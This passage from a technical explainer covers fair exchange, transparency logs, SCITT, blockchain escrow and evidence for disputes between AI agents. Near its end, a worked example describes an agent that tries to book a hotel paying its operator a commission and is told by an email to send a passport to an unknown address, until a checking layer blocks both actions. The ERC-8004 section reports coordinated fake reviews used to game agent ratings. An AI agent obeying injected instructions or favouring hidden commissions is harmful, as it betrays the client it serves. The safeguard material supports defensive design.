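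2. At some message, the client first has enough information to read the pages. At some message, the provider first has enough to prove receipt.
3. These can't be the same message, because each message gives new information only to the party that receives it.
4. One party therefore gets what it wants first. Say the client can read the pages after message 7 and the provider would have its proof after message 8.
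5. The client stops after message 7. It has the pages and the provider has no proof, so the protocol wasn't fair.

Splitting the pages into smaller pieces or adding more signatures changes which message is decisive, but there is always a decisive message. Michael Rabin independently reached the same conclusion for two people exchanging secrets.

In 1999, Pagnia and Gärtner proved another impossibility, this time for honest computers that may crash, on a network where every message arrives eventually but may take any length of time. If two such computers could always exchange items fairly, they could also solve consensus, the problem of agreeing on one shared value. Earlier research had shown that they can't be sure of solving consensus if even one may crash, because a crashed computer looks the same as a slow one. *Fair exchange is incomparable to consensus* (Orzan and Torabi Dashti, 2008)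 shows that the two problems aren't equivalent in general, because some methods of detecting crashes make fair exchange possible but not consensus, and others make consensus possible but not fair exchange.

Torabi Dashti and Mauw stress that these results concern separate difficulties, so fixing one leaves the others.

| Result | The parties | The messages | The obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Generals | Honest | May get lost | The last sender can't know whether its message arrived |
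| Even and Yacobi | One may cheat | Arrive on time | One party gets what it wants first and can stop |
| Pagnia and Gärtner | Honest, but may crash | Arrive eventually | Nobody can tell a crash from a delay |

Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved that even with synchronised communication, fair exchange needs an identified participant that everyone trusts beforehand. A dishonest client could therefore still refuse to sign if the network were better.

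Parties can still accept less than full fairness. Pagnia and colleagues rank the possibilities on a scale from F0 to F6. At F6, the system itself ensures that neither side gains an advantage. At the lower levels, an honest party gets only enough evidence to seek a remedy elsewhere, for example in court. The five plain messages don't give the provider even that much evidence, because a provider with no acknowledgement can't prove that it delivered anything.

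### A third party that usually stays out

The simplest solution is to send everything through the third party. The provider sends it the pages, the client sends it the signed receipt, and once it has both, it forwards the pages to the client and the receipt to the provider. This works, but the third party has to handle every job, including the great majority in which nobody cheats.

*Optimistic Fair Exchange of Digital Signatures* (Asokan, Shoup and Waidner) describes a protocol that involves the third party only when something goes wrong. Each promised signature or key is encrypted so that only the third party can decrypt it, but the recipient can still check that the encrypted message contains what was promised.

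After sending the locked pages, the provider would exchange their key for the client's receipt:

1. The provider sends the key in a sealed envelope.
2. The client checks the envelope and sends its signed receipt in another.
3. The provider checks that envelope and sends the key itself.
4. The client sends the receipt itself.

If both sides behave, the third party never hears about the job. Otherwise, what happens depends on which message is missing:

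- **The client's envelope never arrives.** The provider asks the third party to cancel. The third party records this, and will not open the provider's envelope afterwards.
- **The key never arrives.** The client gives the third party the provider's envelope and its own receipt. The third party opens the envelope for the client and keeps the receipt for the provider.
- **The receipt never arrives.** The provider gives the third party the client's envelope, and gets the receipt from inside it.

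Requests to the third party can also conflict, in which case its first decision determines the outcome for both sides. If the client has already obtained the key from the third party when the provider tries to cancel, the provider gets the receipt instead. If the third party has already opened the client's envelope for the provider, the provider can no longer cancel, so the client can still get the key.

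The recipient checks the envelope through repeated random tests. In each round, the sender prepares some scrambled data, and the recipient randomly chooses which of two parts to inspect. A cheating sender has about a 50% chance of passing one round. Asokan and colleagues suggest 40 rounds, which lowers the chance of passing them all to about one in a trillion. Their example for one common type of signature transmits about 4 kilobytes of data, so the method was already practical in 1998.

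Earlier optimistic protocols relied on time-outs. A long time-out left one party waiting without knowing the outcome, while a short one exposed the other to cheating. In the protocol by Asokan and colleagues, either side can end the exchange at any time by contacting the third party. The third party has to be honest, eventually reachable, and able to keep a record of every disputed exchange, in principle forever.

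Other accounts give the third party a more forceful role. In *Pessimism of the Will, Optimism of the Intellect*, a 2024 paper on fair protocols, the third party makes the uncooperative side comply, so it needs enough leverage over that side. With sealed envelopes, the third party needs no power over the client because it can take out the receipt itself.

Some items can't be put in such an envelope. Torabi Dashti and Mauw cite a proof that an optimistic protocol can't be fully fair unless the third party can produce one of the items itself or cancel one after delivery. If it can do neither, the wronged party gets only an affidavit, a signed statement that the other side cheated. For receipts, an affidavit may be all the provider needs, because the two companies can agree to accept it in place of the client's signature. They then don't need the special encryption either.

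The party that waits patiently is still at a slight disadvantage. Chadha, Mitchell and colleagues prove in *Contract Signing, Optimism, and Advantage* that this is unavoidable in any protocol that is fair, optimistic and lets each side finish in good time. For example, a client holding the provider's sealed key can delay its reply while it looks for a cheaper translator. If it finds one, it never replies, and the provider eventually cancels. Otherwise, it completes the exchange. The provider can prevent this by cancelling immediately, but then it will also cancel on honest clients with slow connections.

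None of these methods checks the translation. Pagnia and colleagues warn that a simple automatic test is easy to fool, because a seller who knows it looks for certain keywords can write any text that contains them.

### Exchanging a little at a time

Two parties can limit how much either stands to lose, without a third party, by revealing their secrets in small pieces. This is called gradual release. If each has a 128-bit key and they take turns revealing one bit, a party that stops early is at most one bit ahead. The other then has to try at most twice as many possible keys as the one that stopped. This is roughly fair only if both have similar computing power. A party with 1,000 times as much could find about ten more unknown bits in the same time, so it could stop earlier and still recover the other's key.

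In a scheme that Michael Ben-Or and colleagues published in 1990, each message slightly raises the probability that a judge will enforce the contract. If each message adds one percentage point, whoever stops early gains an advantage of at most one point. Torabi Dashti and Mauw note that such schemes need many messages and only approximate a fair exchange.

The translation job allows a simpler version. The provider can send one page and wait for a signed receipt, or for $5, before sending the next. If the client stops signing or paying, the provider loses $5 for one page instead of $200 for the whole job. This suits work that divides into pieces of similar value, but it works badly for a software repair, where the earlier parts may be worthless without the last.

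### Keeping two honest records in agreement

Receipts help when one side may cheat, but honest agents can also end up with different views of who owes what. Chopra and Singh (2009), in *Multiagent Commitment Alignment*, study agents that know only which messages they have sent and received. They write a commitment as

C(debtor, creditor, condition, result),

which means that the debtor promises the creditor the result if the condition comes true. For the translation job this is C(client, provider, 40 pages delivered, $200 paid). Once the pages arrive, the promise to pay is unconditional, and once the client has paid, it no longer exists.

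Two agents are aligned if the debtor recognises every commitment that the creditor believes it is owed. The reverse isn't necessary, because a client that thinks it owes $200 when the provider expects nothing won't cause a dispute.

If messages cross, such as when a cancellation is sent while the pages are on their way, the provider can conclude that it is owed $200 while the client concludes that it owes nothing.

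Chopra and Singh fix such cases by adding a few messages that agents must send, and rules for interpreting them:

- **Priority.** The agreement states whether delivery or cancellation wins if they cross. If delivery wins, a client that receives the pages after cancelling must send a new, unconditional promise to pay. If cancellation wins, a provider that learns of it after delivering must release the client from payment.
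- **Notice that the condition is met.** If the provider learns from someone else that its pages have arrived, it must tell the client.
- **Notice that the debtor has performed.** If the client's bank pays the $200, the client must tell the provider.
- **Delegation.** If an agent passes its commitment to a subcontractor, the subcontractor must make its own promise to the creditor.
- **Repeats.** A second copy of an offer has no effect, even if it arrives after a rejection. A client that wants another 40 pages on the same terms needs a new order number.

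Chopra and Singh prove that, under these rules, agents are always aligned once they have sent the required notices and no messages are in transit. An agent doesn't need the other's permission to cancel. If each side instead had to wait for an acknowledgement before any change took effect, a client couldn't cancel without the provider's cooperation.

The proof assumes that no messages get lost and that messages from one agent to another arrive in the order they were sent. It also assumes that both agents interpret the messages the same way, so it wouldn't help two agents that count "pages" differently. It doesn't cover cheating. If delivery has priority over cancellation, for instance, a provider could read the cancellation, deliver anyway and pretend that the messages had crossed.

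Chopra and Singh acknowledged in *Generalized Commitment Alignment* (2015) that shortcomings in their first approach limited its practical use. *Tosca* (2017) extends alignment to deadlines, commitments that contain other commitments, and more of the stages a commitment can pass through. It also connects commitments to the rules for exchanging messages, since agents may get stuck waiting for each other or receive contradictory messages. Research on such message protocols has continued, including a 2025 toolsuite for building systems of agents from them.

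### What the parties should agree about silence

The five signed messages are often enough for two companies that want to keep trading. They fix the terms, identify the exact files that arrived and record whether the client approved them. They can also prevent a dispute. If the client's acknowledgement at 16:53 lists only 38 hashes, the provider can see which two pages are missing and resend them before 17:00. If the client has signed for all 40, it can't later claim it received only 38.

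Signed receipts can't show why one side stopped replying. The client's agent may have crashed, its reply may have been lost, or its operator may have decided not to pay. The two sides therefore have to agree in advance how to treat silence. They might agree that the order lapses if no acceptance arrives by 14:15, that the client owes nothing if the provider misses the 17:00 deadline, and that the work counts as accepted unless the client signs an objection within 24 hours of delivery.

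The 24-hour objection period must start with an event that the provider can prove without the client's help. Otherwise the client could keep the period from starting by refusing to acknowledge delivery. Pagnia and colleagues point out that only the recipient knows when an item arrived, so even a trusted third party can't settle a claim that it came too late. The parties can avoid this question by agreeing that delivery happens when the provider deposits the pages, or their key, with an outside service that records the time. The recorded time then determines whether the provider met the 17:00 deadline and when the objection period starts. The client bears the risk of collecting the pages or key late.

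If a client's silence counts as rejection, the client can keep the pages without paying. If it counts as acceptance, a provider can deliver worthless work and hope that the client's agent is offline. Acceptance is usually the better default for small jobs, because an honest client can avoid the loss by sending one signed objection, while an honest provider cannot make the client sign. The objection period should be long enough for the client to recover from a crash and check the work.

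Torabi Dashti and Mauw illustrate how to remove the incentive to stay silent. A taxi passenger tears a €100 note in half, gives one half to the driver and promises the other on arrival. The passenger can't spend the remaining half, so gains nothing by keeping it. Locking the client's $200 in escrow can have a similar effect, unless the client gets the money back whenever it fails to reply.

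## When does a dispute need a shared log or a blockchain?

Signed receipts are usually enough when only the two companies need to see them. Once others rely on the record, a provider that keeps its own log can show the client one version and the marketplace another, which cryptographers call equivocation. Moving the entries to a shared log stops the provider from doing this, but the log's operator could then equivocate instead. A transparency log lets outsiders detect an operator who does.

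### How a transparency log works

A transparency log arranges its hashes in a Merkle tree, which is essentially the tree that Crosby and Wallach proposed in 2009. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, give an example with seven entries. The operator builds the tree in four steps:

1. It hashes each entry, which gives *h*₁ to *h*₇.
2. It hashes neighbouring pairs, so that *h*₁₂ = H(*h*₁, *h*₂), and likewise for *h*₃₄ and *h*₅₆. Since *h*₇ has no partner, it moves up unchanged.
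3. It does the same again, which gives *h*₁₂₃₄ = H(*h*₁₂, *h*₃₄) and *h*₅₆₇ = H(*h*₅₆, *h*₇).
4. It hashes these two together to get a single hash, the root.

The operator signs the root together with the number of entries to create the log's checkpoint. Changing any entry would change the root.

Suppose entry 4 is the inbox host's receipt for page 12, and the provider wants to prove that the log contains it. The provider sends the client the receipt and an inclusion proof, which consists of the three hashes *h*₃, *h*₁₂ and *h*₅₆₇. The client hashes the receipt to get *h*₄, combines it with *h*₃ to get *h*₃₄, combines that with *h*₁₂ to get *h*₁₂₃₄, and combines that with *h*₅₆₇ to get the root. If the result matches the signed root, the receipt is in the log. Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof, so a log with a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes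 at 32 bytes each.

A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries since an earlier checkpoint. If the client kept the root from when the log had four entries, it holds *h*₁₂₃₄. The operator sends *h*₅₆₇, and the client checks that the two hashes combine to give today's root. If the operator had altered entry 2 since the checkpoint, the result would not match. Proofs from other checkpoints take more hashes. A client with a checkpoint for three entries needs four, some to rebuild its old root and the rest to reach the new one. For a log of a million entries, the formula from Laurie and colleagues gives a maximum of 21 hashes.

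### What website certificates can teach

Laurie and colleagues designed their logs for a different kind of false record. When a browser connects to a website, it relies on a certificate in which a company called a certification authority vouches for the site's public key. An authority that makes a mistake or gets hacked may issue a certificate for a bank's website to an impostor, and the bank might never find out. Certificate Transparency has authorities publish their certificates in open logs, where the bank can look for any it didn't request. The logs don't prevent bad certificates, and the bank still has to get them withdrawn.

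This works because the bank knows which certificates it ordered. In the translation dispute, only the client is likely to recognise "40 pages delivered" as false, so the client has to watch the log. A marketplace that never saw the pages could read the same entry without noticing anything wrong.

The design also gives certificate authorities a reason to log every certificate. When a log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed timestamp, and browsers can refuse any certificate that comes without one. The two companies could copy this by agreeing that a delivery counts only if it appears in the log. The provider would have good reason to log every delivery, though no added reason to log its failed uploads.

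A signed timestamp is only a promise to add the certificate to the log. Someone who holds one can later demand an inclusion proof, and an operator that can't produce it has broken its promise. But Laurie and colleagues concede that an operator could show different users different trees, each internally consistent. They conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

### Outside witnesses

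Newer transparency logs deal with this by adding witnesses, which are servers run by other organisations. Each witness stores the last checkpoint it signed. When the operator publishes a new checkpoint, it sends the witness a consistency proof, and the witness adds its signature if the proof is correct. *tlog cosignature*, a specification for these signatures, shows a checkpoint for a log with 20,852,163 entries, followed by the signatures of the operator and one witness. An inclusion proof for a log of that size needs at most 25 hashes, or 800 bytes.

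The witnesses' signatures are attached to the checkpoint, so the client can check them without contacting anyone. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda says this protects against split views better than Certificate Transparency does. He adds that users of the newer logs check inclusion proofs, while browsers using Certificate Transparency accept a signed timestamp instead.

One witness's signature means only that the log has grown consistently since that witness last looked. It doesn't rule out a second version that the witness never saw. The client therefore asks for signatures from at least *N* of an agreed list of *M* witnesses. An honest witness will sign only one of two conflicting versions, while a dishonest one may sign both. If *f* witnesses are dishonest, the two versions can collect at most *M* + *f* signatures between them, and the operator needs 2*N*. It can therefore equivocate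 only if

*f* ≥ 2*N* − *M*.

With five witnesses and a threshold of three, the operator needs only one dishonest witness to get two conflicting trees signed. Raising the threshold to four means the operator needs three, but then nobody can get a valid checkpoint while two witnesses are offline. Both figures assume that everyone trusts the same five witnesses. If the client and the marketplace trusted entirely different witnesses, the operator could show each set of witnesses a different tree without needing a dishonest one.

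Witnesses don't read the entries, so the provider's false "40 pages uploaded" would collect the same signatures as a true entry. Transparency.dev's *can i get a witness network* gives the example of a log of firmware (the software built into devices), whose witnesses could not tell whether the firmware is legitimate. Witnesses also can't help if the operator refuses to log an entry, because they never see it. A provider whose receipts keep getting refused has to find another log.

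### SCITT and the drafts for agents

The IETF has turned this design into a general architecture called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026) wrote *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* with software in mind, but they intend the architecture to work for other kinds of product too. A software supplier could, for example, sign a statement that it has scanned a program for malware. The IETF published the architecture in June 2026 as a Proposed Standard, the first of its two levels of standard.

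The provider could log its delivery under SCITT as follows:

1. It signs a statement listing the 40 files, with its own name and the order number.
2. A transparency service checks the signature and applies its registration policy, which sets out whose statements it accepts. The service must log the policy too, so that auditors can later check whether it followed its own rules.
3. The service adds the statement to its log.
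4. It returns a signed receipt containing an inclusion proof, which anyone can check offline.

This receipt shows that the service logged the statement, not that the client got the pages. Birkholz and colleagues write that registering a statement "only proves it was produced by an Issuer", meaning whoever signed it. Signers can register some statements and withhold others, and the log's order may differ from the order of signing. Someone who discovers an error adds a corrected statement, and the old one stays. Services must be able to supply inclusion proofs, but consistency proofs are optional, so valid receipts alone don't rule out a second version of the log.

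*A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) adapts the architecture to agents. The agent's side signs a record of each action, chains the records together, and can wrap each one in a second signature for registration. The transparency service must check the inner signature and refuse the record if it can't verify it. Otherwise, a customer whose own signature is accepted could use it to register a record forged in someone else's name. The service must also check that each record belongs to the chain it is filed under, so that nobody can insert a record from last month's order into this one.

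According to Toraman, such a record can't establish that a particular person approved this exact action beforehand, that the receiving system reported success, or that the intended effect occurred. A record marked "EXECUTED" shows only that the agent's side dispatched or attempted the action. For page 12, this means the provider says it tried to upload the page.

Toraman's draft also limits what the checking program may report. Suppose the client produces a checkpoint that seems to show the provider has cut off the end of its log, but nobody can verify the checkpoint's signature. The program must report an unverified checkpoint and must not report missing entries. Otherwise, anyone could fabricate evidence against the provider by submitting a bad file. Even when the signature is good, the program may report only that the log and the checkpoint disagree, since the cause could be deletion,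 a second version of the log or a signing error.

The draft is one person's proposal. In early November 2026, no IETF group backed it, and nobody had published a repeatable test of registering its records with an outside service. It expires in February 2027 unless Toraman renews it. In a rival draft, *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, Emirdag (2026) has an independent "evidence custodian" run the log, which would suit two companies that distrust each other. In another, *Agent Action Capsules*, Mih (2026) wants agents to record refusals and errors as well, because a log containing only successes can't show that any safeguard ever worked. Sello, whose receipts come from the called service, also depends on a log of this general kind.

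### What a blockchain adds

A transparency log still has one operator, who decides what goes in and in what order. On a blockchain, many computers make these decisions together, and the people who run them need not trust each other. The computers all agree on one order of transactions and carry them out in that order, so they arrive at the same balances (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026, *AgentValve*). Reaching this agreement is called the consensus problem, and it can be unsolvable if messages may be delayed without limit. Blockchains get around this by assuming that messages usually arrive within some time limit, or by accepting a small chance that a recent entry will be reversed.

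The computers can also run programs, called smart contracts, that hold money, so payment can depend directly on the record. Suppose the client has received the 40 pages in a locked file and has put $200 into a contract. The contract pays the provider if the provider publishes the right key by 17:00. It checks the key by comparing its hash with one both sides agreed on earlier. If the contract hasn't paid the provider by 17:00, the client can take the money back. A transaction either takes effect completely or not at all, so the provider can't collect the money without revealing the key.

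The blockchain serves as the third party in this escrow, which is consistent with the proof that two parties can't exchange items fairly by themselves. The contract can't evaluate Spanish text, so the provider still gets paid if the key opens a file of rubbish. ERC-8183, a proposed Ethereum standard, adds an evaluator to this kind of escrow.

A single agreed order also matters when several transactions draw on the same limit. Zhang and colleagues consider clients who will risk only a limited amount of money on a group of unknown providers. If the limit is $20 and two payments of $15 arrive at the same time, either would be acceptable alone, but together they exceed the limit. The blockchain puts one before the other, and the contract rejects the later one.

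### When nobody needs to agree on one order

*The Consensus Number of a Cryptocurrency* (Guerraoui et al., 2019) proves that ordinary payments don't require the network to agree on a single order for all transactions. Suppose a client has $200 in an account that only it can spend from. It can cheat only by promising the same $200 to two providers. To prevent this, the client numbers its payments, and each recipient waits until enough other computers confirm that they have seen the same payment under that number. Payments into the account can arrive in any order because they only increase the balance, so the network never has to decide whether this client's payment came before or after a stranger's.

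The consensus number of a shared object is the largest number of computers it can help reach agreement when some may crash. For accounts with one owner each, it is 1, the lowest possible value. If up to *k* people can spend from the same account, it is *k*, because those *k* people need to agree on who spends first.

The same reasoning shows which parts of the translation job need an agreed order. A delivery record has one author, who can number its entries, so witnesses or exchanged checkpoints are enough to stop the author from showing different versions to different people. A direct payment of $200 also has one author. The contract that holds the money does need an agreed order, like an account with two owners, because the provider may try to withdraw the money with a key while the client tries to withdraw it with a refund request. But only those two have to accept the order, so they could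 let a bank or the marketplace decide which request came first. They could also do this when the client sends a cancellation and the provider sends a delivery before either has received the other's message.

### Comparing the options

| | Copies signed by both sides | Log run by one party | Witnessed log | Blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could rewrite an entry | Both signers together | The operator, unless someone else kept a checkpoint | The operator with enough dishonest witnesses | A large share of the computers running it |
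| Who could keep an entry out | Either side, by not signing | The operator | The operator | Enough of those computers acting together |
| Cost | Almost nothing | A server | A server, plus a small check by each witness | A fee for each transaction |
| Delay | One exchange of messages | One message to the operator | The wait for enough witnesses to sign | Seconds, or minutes for an entry to become final |
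| Who can read it | The two sides | Anyone the operator admits | Anyone the operator admits (the witnesses need only hashes) | Everyone, for good |

Two companies that mostly need proof against each other should start with signed copies. A shared log becomes worthwhile when others rely on the same entries, as in a marketplace with hundreds of providers. If all the providers trust the marketplace, it can run the log itself. If they suspect that it favours some of them, it should add witnesses. A blockchain makes sense when the parties can't agree on anyone to hold the money or decide the order of entries, which is most likely among strangers in an open market.

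Fees are no longer the main objection to blockchains. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that writing a short feedback record cost a median of $0.055 on Ethereum and $0.0027 on Base, a cheaper network. Writing 40 separate page records would therefore cost about $2.20 on Ethereum or $0.11 on Base. The provider could also hash the 40 records together and pay to write a single record.

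Combining the two designs spreads the fee over even more entries. *Witnessing Sigstore's transparency log from the Ethereum blockchain* (losfair, 2024) describes a program that posts the root of the Rekor log to a smart contract. One posted root covers every entry up to that point. The entries stay in the cheap log, and the blockchain acts as a witness whose past signatures the log's operator can't change.

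### What the Ethereum registries for agents recorded

Both kinds of ledger are good at keeping entries intact. The best evidence on whether this also helps anyone judge an agent's work comes from ERC-8004, a proposed standard that went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. Its identity registry gives each agent a permanent number, its reputation registry stores clients' feedback, and its validation registry is meant to hold independent checks of agents' work.

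Xiong and colleagues collected every event in the identity and reputation registries on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026. They also gathered the files the entries pointed to and data on payments made through x402, a system that lets agents pay as part of a web request.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
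| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Feedback with no payment proof or task link | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

A reviewer can attach a file that names a payment or a task, but the standard doesn't require one and the contract doesn't check it. On Ethereum, only about 40 of the 3,058 records had either. Because reviewers might have paid without saying so, the researchers also checked whether each reviewer on Base had paid anyone in the currency and format that x402 uses there. Only 6.2% had. This check would miss reviewers who paid in some other way, but that is unlikely to explain the other 93.8%.

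To find fake reviewers, Xiong and colleagues traced who first funded each reviewer's wallet and flagged reviewers whose wallets traced back to the same source. A shared source is suspicious but not proof, because one company could fund wallets for many real customers. The suspicion is stronger here because groups with a common source also gave long lists of agents the same scores and labels. One reviewer on Base rated a single agent 1,181 times. On BNB Smart Chain, 76 reviewers wrote all 29,444 records.

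Liu (2026), in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, found similar concentration among the first 10,000 agents, all of which appeared within eight hours of the launch. About ten weeks later, those agents had 980 feedback records, 645 of them (65.8%) from one address.

Moving an agent's score was also very cheap. The registry's built-in summary is a plain average, and a rating can be almost any number. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, a single rating of

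(*n* + 1)*τ* − *nm*

moves the average to any target *τ*. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552 of them, averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have brought it down to zero. Capping ratings at 100 would help less than one might expect. An agent with four ratings averaging 85 needs only two more ratings of 100 to reach 90, and the median agent on each network needed just one. On Base, that rating cost $0.0027, while the median agent had received $0.70 in payments.

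The scores also mixed different quantities. Some Ethereum reviewers used the label "review" for marks out of 5, and others used it for marks out of 100. On Base, 730 of the ratings above 100 were revenue figures.

ERC-8004 was not designed for callers to rely on the raw average of review scores. According to Xiong and colleagues, the standard warns that fake identities can distort unfiltered scores, makes callers choose whose reviews to count, and leaves scoring to services outside the blockchain. It deliberately keeps the ledger simple so that different services can interpret the same feedback. The registries did preserve the feedback they received, and a few outside scoring services already exist, such as Helixa on Base. But these services have to start from the same records, and if a reviewer never linked a review to a real task, no scoring method can recover that link. The standard also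 depends on a general system for rating reviewers, which had not appeared by the time of the study.

Xiong and colleagues recommend tying each piece of feedback to a payment or a confirmed task, using medians, and limiting the influence of each source of funds. Proof of payment would make fake reviews more expensive, but a provider could still pay itself from a second wallet and get most of the money back.

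AgentValve, a system by Zhang and colleagues, limits the damage in another way, by allowing a payment only along a chain of participants who have each agreed to trust the next one up to some amount. If honest participants have extended two lines of trust worth $10 each to a group of cheats, honest clients can have at most $20 at risk with the group at any one time, however many identities it invents. The limit held in tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, and approving a typical payment cost $0.04 to $0.21. The system needs some trustworthy participants to begin with, and it relies on feedback from the two sides about how a job went.

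The validation registry comes closest to what a dispute over finished work requires. A validator might repeat the task, losing a deposit if its verdict is wrong, or supply a cryptographic proof that a certain model ran. Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment of this registry on the three main networks by 13 May 2026, and Liu also reports that it held no meaningful data. So for the agents in these studies, the ledger recorded who claimed to be satisfied but included almost no evidence of whether those claims were justified.

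### Keeping a shared record private

Publishing a hash instead of a document doesn't hide the contents if they are easy to guess. If the client logs the hash of "price: $200", a competitor can hash every whole-dollar price up to $10,000 in a fraction of a second and see which one matches. A competitor can guess names, email addresses and dates the same way. The usual remedy is to add a long random number to the text before hashing it. The two companies keep this number secret and reveal it only to whoever decides the dispute. If they lose it, they can no longer show what text the hash came from.

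The companies can also encrypt the whole entry, which Birkholz and colleagues allow because a SCITT service doesn't have to read a statement to log it. An encrypted entry can still reveal who signed it and when. A competitor could estimate the provider's sales by counting its entries, or learn that a retailer has just ordered Polish translations if the firm it hired does nothing else. Birkholz and colleagues warn that someone who compares the log with related storage systems could work out when items were built, signed and uploaded.

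Permanent records can also conflict with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right to have their personal data erased, with exceptions that include data a company needs for a legal claim. Product pages rarely contain personal data, but the log might name the employee who approved the purchase. Nobody can remove that name from a Merkle tree without changing the root, and a public blockchain has no operator to handle an erasure request.

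The safest approach is to keep names and documents in an ordinary database and log only a hash computed from the data and a random number. Once the document and the random number are deleted, the remaining hash is practically impossible to match to anyone. Destroying the key to an encrypted entry has a similar effect, as long as no copy of the key survives and nobody breaks the encryption later. A regulator may still ask whether anybody could link what remains to a person. Deletion also destroys evidence, so the companies should keep the documents until the deadlines for objections and legal claims have passed.

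### Logs shared between organisations

Reid and colleagues, who wrote their August 2026 study at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, recommend three foundations for agents that work across company boundaries:

- **Shared identity.** Anyone in the arrangement can check which organisation stands behind an agent. Without this, an investigator may trace an action to an agent that belongs to none of the participants.
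- **A shared, trusted log.** Each participant can verify that the others haven't altered it.
- **Signed segments.** Each organisation signs the record of what its own agents did on its own systems.

Shared agent identities let investigators join records that would otherwise stop at each company's boundary. The provider's record would end with an upload, the client's would begin with an arrival, and the shared identities would show that both entries concern the same two agents. The companies don't have to open their systems to each other, and they can use any log that the participants can check, whether or not it is a blockchain.

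The study also recommends ways to prove a claim without revealing the details behind it, such as showing that an account has enough funds without giving the balance. A Merkle tree is a simple way to do this. The provider can prove that the log contains the receipt for page 12 by giving the client that receipt and a few hashes, and the client learns nothing about the provider's other customers.

Reid and colleagues apply most of their privacy controls before a company shares data with another organisation, because the company can't take the data back afterwards. The participants should map which data they will exchange and check this against their legal and contractual duties. Agents can work with placeholders, such as a code in place of a customer's name, while separate software fills in only the values that the recipient may see. The participants should also agree in advance how to respond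 together to a leak.

All this depends on rules the participants have accepted. Reid and colleagues point out that in open environments no one can require every agent to have a verified identity or use a common log, so coverage will always be partial. They also describe a hypothetical reputation pool in which agents rate each other and collude to distort the scores, with no operator responsible for the result. The ERC-8004 measurements suggest that this has already begun. A client that finds its translator through such a registry should therefore give the score little weight and look for past jobs it can trace to a payment and to a customer it can contact.

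## Who decides whether the work met the agreement?

Suppose the inbox host's records and the client's signed receipt both show 40 different pages arriving at 16:52, but the client refuses to pay because it thinks the Spanish reads badly. More evidence of delivery won't help, since both sides already agree on what arrived. Somebody has to compare the pages with the order, and the two companies will find it much easier to agree on who before the work starts.

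### Acceptance tests

An acceptance test is a procedure whose result both sides have agreed to treat as final on whether the work meets the order. The translation order could require that:

- the delivery contains one file for each of the 40 product numbers
- every product code and measurement in an English page also appears in the Spanish one
- the Spanish follows the client's glossary
- a named reviewer reads eight pages and finds each of them natural enough to publish

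A script can check the first three in seconds. The fourth needs a reviewer, but the order still specifies who reviews the work, how many pages they read and what standard they apply. If the order includes the hashes of the script and the reviewer's instructions, the provider's signed acceptance covers them too.

The companies should agree on the test early, while neither side knows which test would favour it. Once the pages exist, the client can look for a strict reviewer and the provider for a lenient one. The provider also needs to know the test to set its price, since satisfying a careful reader costs more than passing a scripted check.

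A provider that knows the test may do only what the test checks. Random sampling limits this, as long as nobody knows beforehand which eight pages the reviewer will get. If ten of the 40 pages are bad, the sample has a 92% chance of including at least one of them. If only two are bad, the chance falls to 36%, so a client that can't tolerate a single bad page has to pay for more pages to be reviewed.

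Tomašev and colleagues propose "contract-first decomposition", under which an agent delegates a task only if somebody can check the result precisely. If the result is too subjective or checking it would take too many resources, the agent splits the task until each piece matches an available test. The client could separate the tables of measurements, which a script can check, from the sales text, which needs a reader. Splitting doesn't always work, though, because judging whether 40 pages sound like the same company requires considering them all together.

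Prediction markets show how written criteria can fail. On Polymarket, people bet on future events, and the site pays out according to rules written for each question. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, describe a market with over $200 million in trading on whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy would wear a suit in public before July 2025. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and traders argued about whether this was a suit. The final ruling was "No", which many traders called unfair.

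Market creators sometimes clarify the rules later. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, matched these clarifications with the technical requests for a market's outcome. In 83% of the 1,711 matches, the clarification came after the request had opened but before anyone had proposed an answer. A late clarification may prevent a worse argument, but in a paid job it can also change the price. If the client explained what it meant by "natural" only after the provider had translated 20 pages, the provider might have to redo them without extra pay.

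Clearer rules may not prevent most disputes. Wen and colleagues gave four AI models the rules of 1,098 markets, half of which had led to disputes, and asked whether each market had been disputed. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They conclude that disputes arise mainly from later events, such as conflicting news reports, but the models may have missed weaknesses in the wording.

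### Programs and proofs as judges

If a script is the whole test, both sides can run it and get the same answer. But the provider may not want to hand over the pages before it is sure of payment. A zero-knowledge proof lets the provider show that a file passes the agreed script without revealing the file. The provider could prove that its encrypted pages contain every product code, then exchange the decryption key for the money. The proof covers only what the script checks, which does not include the style of the Spanish.

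*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) requires an agent to prove mathematically, before every action, that the action can't break the contract. The agent works inside a program called the Airlock, which holds the payment and controls the agent's tools. The Airlock runs a tool only if the agent's proof is correct. The agent has the harder task, because finding a proof is usually much harder than checking one.

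In their worked example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract caps the travel budget at €2,000, allows the agent to send the passport only to the consulate, and requires a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10 for every hotel. The Airlock also holds the agency's €300 fee. The session goes as follows:

1. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating, so no valid proof exists and the booking fails.
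2. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5. It asks again and gets the same 5.
3. It finds a hotel rated 8 and books it for €900.
4. An email tells it to send the passport to an unknown address. The Airlock blocks this.
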